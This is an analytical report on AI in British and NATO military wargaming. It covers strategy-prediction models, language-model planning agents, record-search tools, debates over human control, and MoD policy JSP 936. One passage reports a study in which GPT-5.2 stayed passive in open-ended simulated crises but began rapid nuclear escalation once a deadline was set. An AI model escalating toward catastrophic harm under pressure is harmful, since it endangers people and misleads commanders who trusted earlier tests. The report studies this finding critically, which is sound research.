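For the strategy model, the team used software to sort 8,768 games into seven groups by features such as spending on aircraft. They watched samples and named each group, for example "air" or "all-in", a very early attack that neglects the economy. They then trained a neural network to recognise the groups during play. Its accuracy was 57% overall, 30% in the first two minutes and 81% after ten minutes. Always guessing the largest group would be right about 25% of the time, so the early predictions were barely useful. A typical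 game lasts about 15 minutes, which leaves limited time to act on the later, more accurate predictions.

Those figures also depend on giving the strategy model true information about the opponent, which a player does not have. When the team instead fed estimates from the hidden-unit model into a simplified version, it predicted an all-in attack in every game. Its F1 score, which combines how often its predictions are right with how many real cases it finds, fell from 0.49 to 0.015 out of a possible 1. Adjusting the estimates to look more like real data raised the score only to 0.065. Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues call this too poor to be useful. They suggest retraining the strategy model on the imperfect estimates, which might well help, but they had not yet tried it. The failure may be the study's most important result for the human agent collective, because the collective depends on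 agents using each other's output.

The team also asked ten people to compare three versions of the display, with graphs, written explanations or no explanations. Sanchez discloses in *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2* that the participants were internal employees. They watched video clips rather than using the assistants in their own games. Most preferred the graphs. They trusted both kinds of explanation more than the display without any, but none of the displays seemed efficient for live play, and some participants thought the tool would be more useful for reviewing a game afterwards. Telling them that the model was 68% or 88% accurate did not significantly change their trust, which depended more on whether its predictions seemed useful. They wanted the tool to give them information rather than orders. Expert players also wanted to see unlikely strategies, because they expected opponents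 to deceive them.

The supplier, Cambridge Consultants, gives a more enthusiastic account in *Human-machine command and control teamwork for the military*, where a director says that the work clearly showed AI "allowing better, faster, decision-making". The study measured the models' accuracy and what ten colleagues thought of the display, but it did not measure decisions.

### Language models in operational planning

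MSC2's planning researchers used language models for a less clearly defined task, operational-level planning, which turns a government's strategic aims into a framework for the fighting units' actions. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues began with 65 ideas for improving this planning and selected eight with Dstl and the ministry's doctrine centre. Their paper, *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, reports tests of working agents for two of the eight. Both agents supported mission analysis, the early stage in which planners work out the problem and what a solution would require, but neither wrote a complete course of action. The planners led the work and could ignore anything the agents produced.

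The Stakeholder Mapper identified people and groups with an interest in an issue, such as a possible Blue operation, and suggested what each might want. The program retrieved relevant passages from historical documents and a transcript of the planners' discussions. A language model, Falcon 40B, then wrote the descriptions from those passages, and the planners could check the sources. Each request took 10 to 15 minutes, so the planners continued their discussion while they waited.

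The other agent proposed decisive conditions, the changes in a situation that would bring the desired outcome within reach. For an invasion, one might be control of the air over the landing beaches. The agent produced a long list, again with its sources, and checked each item against guidelines based on experts' advice. Planners would normally derive these conditions from weak points in the centre of gravity, their term for the crux of the problem. The agent had too little data on those weak points, so it worked mainly from the desired outcome. The planners found some of its suggestions too deductive, as if it had simply broken the goal into parts, and others too tactical.

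In January and March 2024, the team tested the agents on the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily with two former operational-level planners. Researchers watched the planners work and questioned them afterwards. They also stood in for unfinished parts of a program that passed requests between the planners and the agents. The Stakeholder Mapper showed the planners stakeholders they had not considered and prompted "what if" discussions. The decisive conditions varied in quality, but the planners found some of them new and useful. The planners also spent time working out where the weaker suggestions had come from, which reduced any saving in work.

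Turner and colleagues conclude that the planners and agents were more effective together than either would have been alone. The evidence is thin, because they report no measured comparison with planners working unaided and no independent judges scored the plans. Both planners belonged to the research team, had led the exercise that supplied much of the data, and knew the scenario very well. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that it helped the planners tell good suggestions from bad ones. A planner new to the problem would need the agent more and be less able to spot its mistakes. Choosing a famous campaign probably helped the language model too, since its training text likely included accounts of what happened in Sicily.

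They also argue that accuracy is the wrong standard for this kind of work, because complex problems have no correct plan and a suggestion is useful if it makes planners think. This argument is persuasive for decisive conditions, which are proposals, but less so for the Stakeholder Mapper. A claim that a particular group would support a landing can be false, and a plan that relies on it can fail.

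Language models have improved a great deal since Falcon 40B, so the quality of its suggestions is a poor guide to what a similar agent could produce now. But a better model would not fix the design of the test. Turner and colleagues want to repeat it with an unfamiliar scenario, planners who have not seen it before, time pressure and sparse data. They would also need more records of how planners think. Turner, Roberts and colleagues (2024) note in their slides for *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* that their agents drew on planning discussions from a five-day exercise, and that such data is not readily available.

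## Language models and the dispute over machine advice, 2023 to 2026

While MSC2 was under way, Dstl paid for a second review of AI in wargaming, this time by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The 2020 review had concentrated on game-playing programs, but the new one, *Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming* (Knack and Powell, 2023), covered the whole life of a wargame, including its design, analysis and logistics. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a doctoral dissertation by a US Marine Corps officer, Knack and Powell reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, studied cases and held a workshop for specialists from defence and game AI.

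Some of the uses they identified needed only software that already worked elsewhere, such as automatic speech transcription. They classed others as high-risk and high-reward, including AI that proposes courses of action or adjudicates combat. The division makes sense because an analyst can check a doubtful transcript against the recording, but a bad ruling during a game affects everything the players do afterwards. The judgement dates from June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT.

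The technical challenges listed in the report include over-trust, establishing causality and giving AI an awareness of context. The policy challenges include accountability and the danger that AI will take decision-making pressure off the players. Games are often run to create that pressure. If a Blue player can accept a suggested route across the river, the umpires learn less about how the player chooses under stress.

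The last of Knack and Powell's four recommendations was for research into how wargames produce knowledge and how players make decisions. They thought that without this research, AI tools might add uncertainty to a game's results. For strategic games, they also wanted to know which measurable factors affect the outcome and what values decision-makers apply.

They stressed that AI for wargames should be trustworthy and explainable, whereas the 2020 review had called explainability "desirable rather than essential". They probably differed partly because they considered different uses. An analyst can rerun a puzzling game, but an umpire who relies on AI for a ruling has only minutes, and the officers in the room will object if the ruling makes no sense. Language models complicate the matter because they can generate a fluent reason for almost any answer, and that reason may not describe the calculation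 that produced the answer.

### Language models that search game records

Dstl's next published step with language models was in analysis, where mistakes are easier to catch than in adjudication. A scenario in Command can produce a very large record of events. In a six-month study, Frazer-Nash tested whether a language model could answer an analyst's questions about such a record reliably and securely. The public accounts of the study are Frazer-Nash's article *How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation* (2025) and Dstl's later case study *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* (July 2025).

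The team considered several designs, including a language model run on local computers with retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software usually divides the files into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the analyst's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model with the question. If the analyst asks why Blue lost a frigate, the software might retrieve the entries about incoming missiles and the frigate's empty launchers, and the model would use them to write an answer.

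Retrieval works best when the answer lies in a few passages. Suppose the record contains 40 missile launches by Blue, and a user asks how many missiles Blue fired. If the software retrieves only ten of the launches, the model may answer ten. An ordinary database query would return 40, and a language model can write such a query, but Dstl and Frazer-Nash do not say whether they tried this.

The study also aimed to help analysts understand the "key factors" behind a result, which is a harder problem. The record can show that the frigate ran out of missiles before it sank. A summary of that run can suggest testing a larger supply, but an analyst has to run the scenario again with more missiles to find out whether they would have saved the ship.

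To deal with errors, the team built a tool that measures the accuracy and reliability of the model's answers, and tried a set of use cases in two phases. Neither organisation has published the scores. Dstl says in its headline that the models "solve" the challenge, but in the text it says they showed how they "could". Frazer-Nash calls the answer "a resounding yes" and claims a vast reduction in the operator's burden, but gives no times. Its article also mixes up the sides, describing Red as friendly and Blue as the enemy. Anyone who knows wargames will notice this, but the same mistake in a generated summary of losses could mislead an analyst who had not watched the game.

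The study used a local model for secrecy, because the data stays on computers that the user controls instead of going to an outside company's service. Frazer-Nash acknowledged that local models were less powerful than online ones. Local models have improved considerably since the study, so using one probably sacrifices less capability now.

### What supporters expect from machine advice

Using AI to search a finished game is fairly safe. The dispute is about tools that advise a commander on what to do next. Their supporters usually begin by arguing that commanders are short of time. The techUK article on Red Force Response argues that commanders must process more and more data in limited time. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) imagines a Norwegian commander in Tromsø running thousands of Arctic scenarios overnight, with different Russian responses, whereas a staff would traditionally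 compare about three plans.

AI could also save labour after an exercise. In June 2026 NTSA, a US training and simulation association, reported that a speaker, von Butler, had estimated that assessing an exercise like NATO's Steadfast Deterrence takes 200 to 250 people, and that AI could reduce this to 20 or 30. He said the assessment would still require human judgement. The reduction is a forecast, and it depends on how much checking the remaining staff would have to do.

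Black is more interested in what a staff fails to imagine. Black argues that planners mostly assess their own side's plans and give little thought to how a thinking enemy would react. Shared training and doctrine narrow their ideas further. Black cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would not occur to them. An AI opponent without a military education might think of some of the things a staff would miss.

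The strength of this argument depends on the type of AI. A program trained by reinforcement learning finds its tactics in the simulator, so it can arrive at something no officer would have written down. A language model learns from what people have written, including doctrine. Booth (2025), of the US laboratory Sandia, warns that historical data may reinforce existing biases, and a model given a staff's old reports could easily return the staff's own assumptions. It might still remind planners of something well known that they had all forgotten, which is useful but less than Black hopes for. Black's own research is also a reason for caution, because the dissertation's most ambitious system, in which AI commanders direct AI subordinates, did not improve performance in its initial tests.

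### Over-reliance, friction and false precision

Knack and Powell worry that people will rely on a tool more than its quality justifies. One reply is to have the tool explain its suggestions. Bob Chalmers, who leads a section on algorithmic warfare at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told RealClearWire that explanations would give commanders "appropriate confidence" in AI suggestions. In MSC2's small StarCraft II study, explanations raised people's trust, but figures for the model's accuracy made no significant difference. If explanations raise trust in good and bad advice alike, that confidence is not appropriate and over-reliance gets worse. A useful test would include some wrong suggestions and count how many the users reject.

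Another objection concerns friction, Clausewitz's term for the small mishaps that make simple things difficult in war. Mouat (2025), in *AI Opportunities and Problems*, a Defence Academy presentation, lists fragility and single points of failure among the dangers of optimisation. In the river game, a program might find that Blue does best by sending every vehicle over the bridge in the last half-hour of daylight. One broken-down lorry would ruin the plan, but the program won't learn to allow for breakdowns if they never happen in the simulator. The simpler of the two simulators in the Red Force Response experiments left out fuel, fatigue and morale. Developers can add random breakdowns and delays, and the program will then learn to keep something in reserve. But they can add only the kinds of friction they have thought of, and they need data on how often each occurs.

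Mouat also warns about poisoned data, meaning data that an enemy or a careless supplier has corrupted. More runs do not fix the corruption and may hide it behind an impressive number.

Suppose Blue has two plans. Plan A relies on drones and wins 70% of the time if they work, but only 20% if Red jams them. Plan B uses no drones and wins 55% of the time. If the simulator gives jamming a 10% chance, Plan A will win about 65% of its runs, but Plan B is better if the true chance of jamming is above 30%. Ten thousand runs will fix the 65% figure to within about one percentage point, and a commander could reasonably think that settles the question. As with the ambush rule, though, extra runs add no evidence that the 10% is right.

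A staff can answer this objection by varying the assumption. With a fast simulator, they can repeat the runs with jamming at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and tell the commander that the choice depends on whether Red can jam the drones more than about three times in ten. That is better advice than "Plan A, 65%", and a staff would struggle to produce it by hand. The case for many runs therefore holds if the tool reports what its recommendation depends on, but it is much weaker if the tool gives only a ranking, as Montvieux's move-suggestion tool did.

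Similarly, a plan that arrives in ten seconds saves little time if staff need two hours to check it. If they skip the check, they are relying on the tool completely. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, accepts in *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI in Wargaming* that AI has significant potential in wargaming, but argues that using it will require investment in people. That requirement fits poorly with using AI mainly to cut staff.

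### Whether AI can only support a wargame

A more fundamental objection is that using AI as an adviser or player misses the purpose of wargames. Ellison and Shepherd (2025) argue that AI can only play a supporting role as long as the main purpose of wargaming is to assess and improve human decisions. Their paper, *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, was written for a conference in September 2023 and set out to answer Knack and Powell's call for research into how wargames produce knowledge.

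They treat a wargame as a thought experiment. The players build a mental model of the situation from their knowledge and experience, and use it to decide. A decision is valid evidence if it faithfully reflects the player's model, whether or not it succeeds. Success is a poor measure because it may depend on a die roll. The decision alone reveals little about the model, since two players can make the same choice for different reasons. One Blue player may choose the ford because they guess that Red is in the woods, and another because the bridge looks weak.

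Analysts should therefore find out how players reach their decisions, and Ellison and Shepherd think AI would be most useful for this. It could process recordings of discussions and other observations that wargamers rarely have time to study. It could also produce realistic documents, audio and video to draw players into the scenario, or simulate the range of possible decisions so that analysts can compare the players' choices with the alternatives. This last use is a bigger concession than it looks, because the comparison would only be useful if the software played fairly well.

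The argument is convincing for training and education, because an officer does not learn to command by watching software win. But Ellison and Shepherd's list of seven applications of wargames includes capability development, and their conclusion does not apply as easily to games that compare equipment.

The ministry might want to know which of two armoured vehicles gives Blue a better chance of crossing the river. If the true chances were 50% and 60%, analysts would need nearly 400 games with each vehicle to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At one game a day, this would take more than two years, and the players would get better at the scenario over time. AI players could finish the games much sooner, with the same skill throughout. Analysts have good reason to want consistent decisions here, because they are using the games to compare the vehicles.

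AI players alone would not be enough to compare the vehicles. They might exploit faults in the simulator, and they would miss advantages that depend on people, such as a clearer display or a decoy that frightens an inexperienced enemy. A sensible study would use AI to find where the vehicles differ, then ask soldiers to play the cases that matter. Similarly, AI can search widely for new tactics, and people can judge whether a real unit could carry them out.

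Ellison and Shepherd could reply that a comparison without human players is a simulation, and the ministry's definition would support them. Practitioners have argued over the same point. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* quotes Paul Vebber asking whether a game is still a wargame when AI is playing. But the label matters little to an analyst who has to advise on a purchase. Ellison and Shepherd leave AI players outside the scope of their paper, so their conclusion covers only the human-centred games they discuss and does not settle how much of Dstl's analysis needs such games. In *Might wargaming be another instance where*, his slides for the 2023 conference, Ellison (2023) made validity depend partly on which results the designers want, and by that standard the right role for AI changes with the question.

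### Tools and experiments in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 practitioners had enough experience to give specific advice. Booth recommends AI for low-stakes jobs such as routine messages, icons and prototypes. For moderate stakes, Booth suggests time-consuming work that a person can review, such as summarising literature, drafting scenarios and criticising final reports. Booth also accepts AI for high-stakes tasks if users can validate it robustly and other methods are not practical. Booth's slide gives no examples of high-stakes tasks, only three question marks.

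Others were applying AI during play. *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery*, a 2025 talk at the training technology conference ITEC, proposed using language models to summarise players' discussions in real time and pick out the main decisions. In September 2025 the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited centre in Slovenia, ran a mountain warfare game to explore language models as decision support, according to its *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI*.

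On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger ran *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, an experiment that used language models for nearly every job in a wargame at once. The models applied the rules, helped players, commanded sides and generated scenarios. In the first phase, AI played a complete game alone. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that it told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In the second phase, when people joined, the AI taught the rules well but applied them less accurately.

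For the third phase, the team gave the AI its rules in a structured format. For example, a rule that tracked vehicles move more slowly in mud might list the vehicle type, terrain and movement allowance in separate fields, leaving less to interpretation than a paragraph would. The centre reports significantly better rule compliance and clearer adjudication.

A coherent story that contains illegal moves is more dangerous than obvious nonsense, because players may accept it. The improvement suggests that the way people had written the rules caused part of the problem, although the centre gives no error rates and the team had also gained practice by the third phase. Ordinary software could enforce distances and ammunition limits more reliably than any language model, leaving the model to interpret what a player wants to do.

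Also in November 2025, the US-based National Security Institute ran a game for NATO defence attachés with an AI-powered adversary, which it describes in *Playing the Adversary* (2026). Such a system is meant to take actions that reflect a consistent national strategy over time, which is a different test from following rules. This behaviour is closer to what a commander wants from Red than the winning plans that Red Force Response was built to find.

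However, a model that behaves consistently in one setting may behave differently in another. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes simulated crises in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was reliably passive when play was open-ended, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. When the game had a deadline, the model suddenly began a rapid nuclear escalation. This may be realistic, since people also behave differently under deadlines. But advice in a real crisis usually comes with a deadline, and a staff that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

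### The ministry's rules on human responsibility

The Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024). They apply to every defence project that includes AI, so they cover wargame tools as well as weapons. In a 2025 report, the ministry called Part 1 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It promised to review the publication at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a newer edition.

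The policy is based on "meaningful human control", with people keeping responsibility and accountability through "context-appropriate human involvement". Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and staff who work with AI must have suitable qualifications and experience. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, so it does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems.

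These rules favour machine advice in principle. The foreword, which the ministry produced with help from AI, lists faster and more rigorous planning among AI's benefits. The rules also make clear that a commander cannot pass responsibility to the software. They give less guidance on how much checking is enough. A commander who approves a recommended plan after one minute, with no time to examine its assumptions, is formally in control but may be adding nothing to the decision. The term "context-appropriate" allows light checks on a tool that summarises a training game and heavy ones on a tool that advises in battle. Someone still has to decide how heavily to check a procurement study, since the analysis itself puts no one in danger, but soldiers may later depend on the equipment.

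The ministry describes the publication as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. Projects that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a training tool made with Dstl. Outsiders therefore cannot see which checks the ministry would expect of a program that suggests moves or summarises a wargame.
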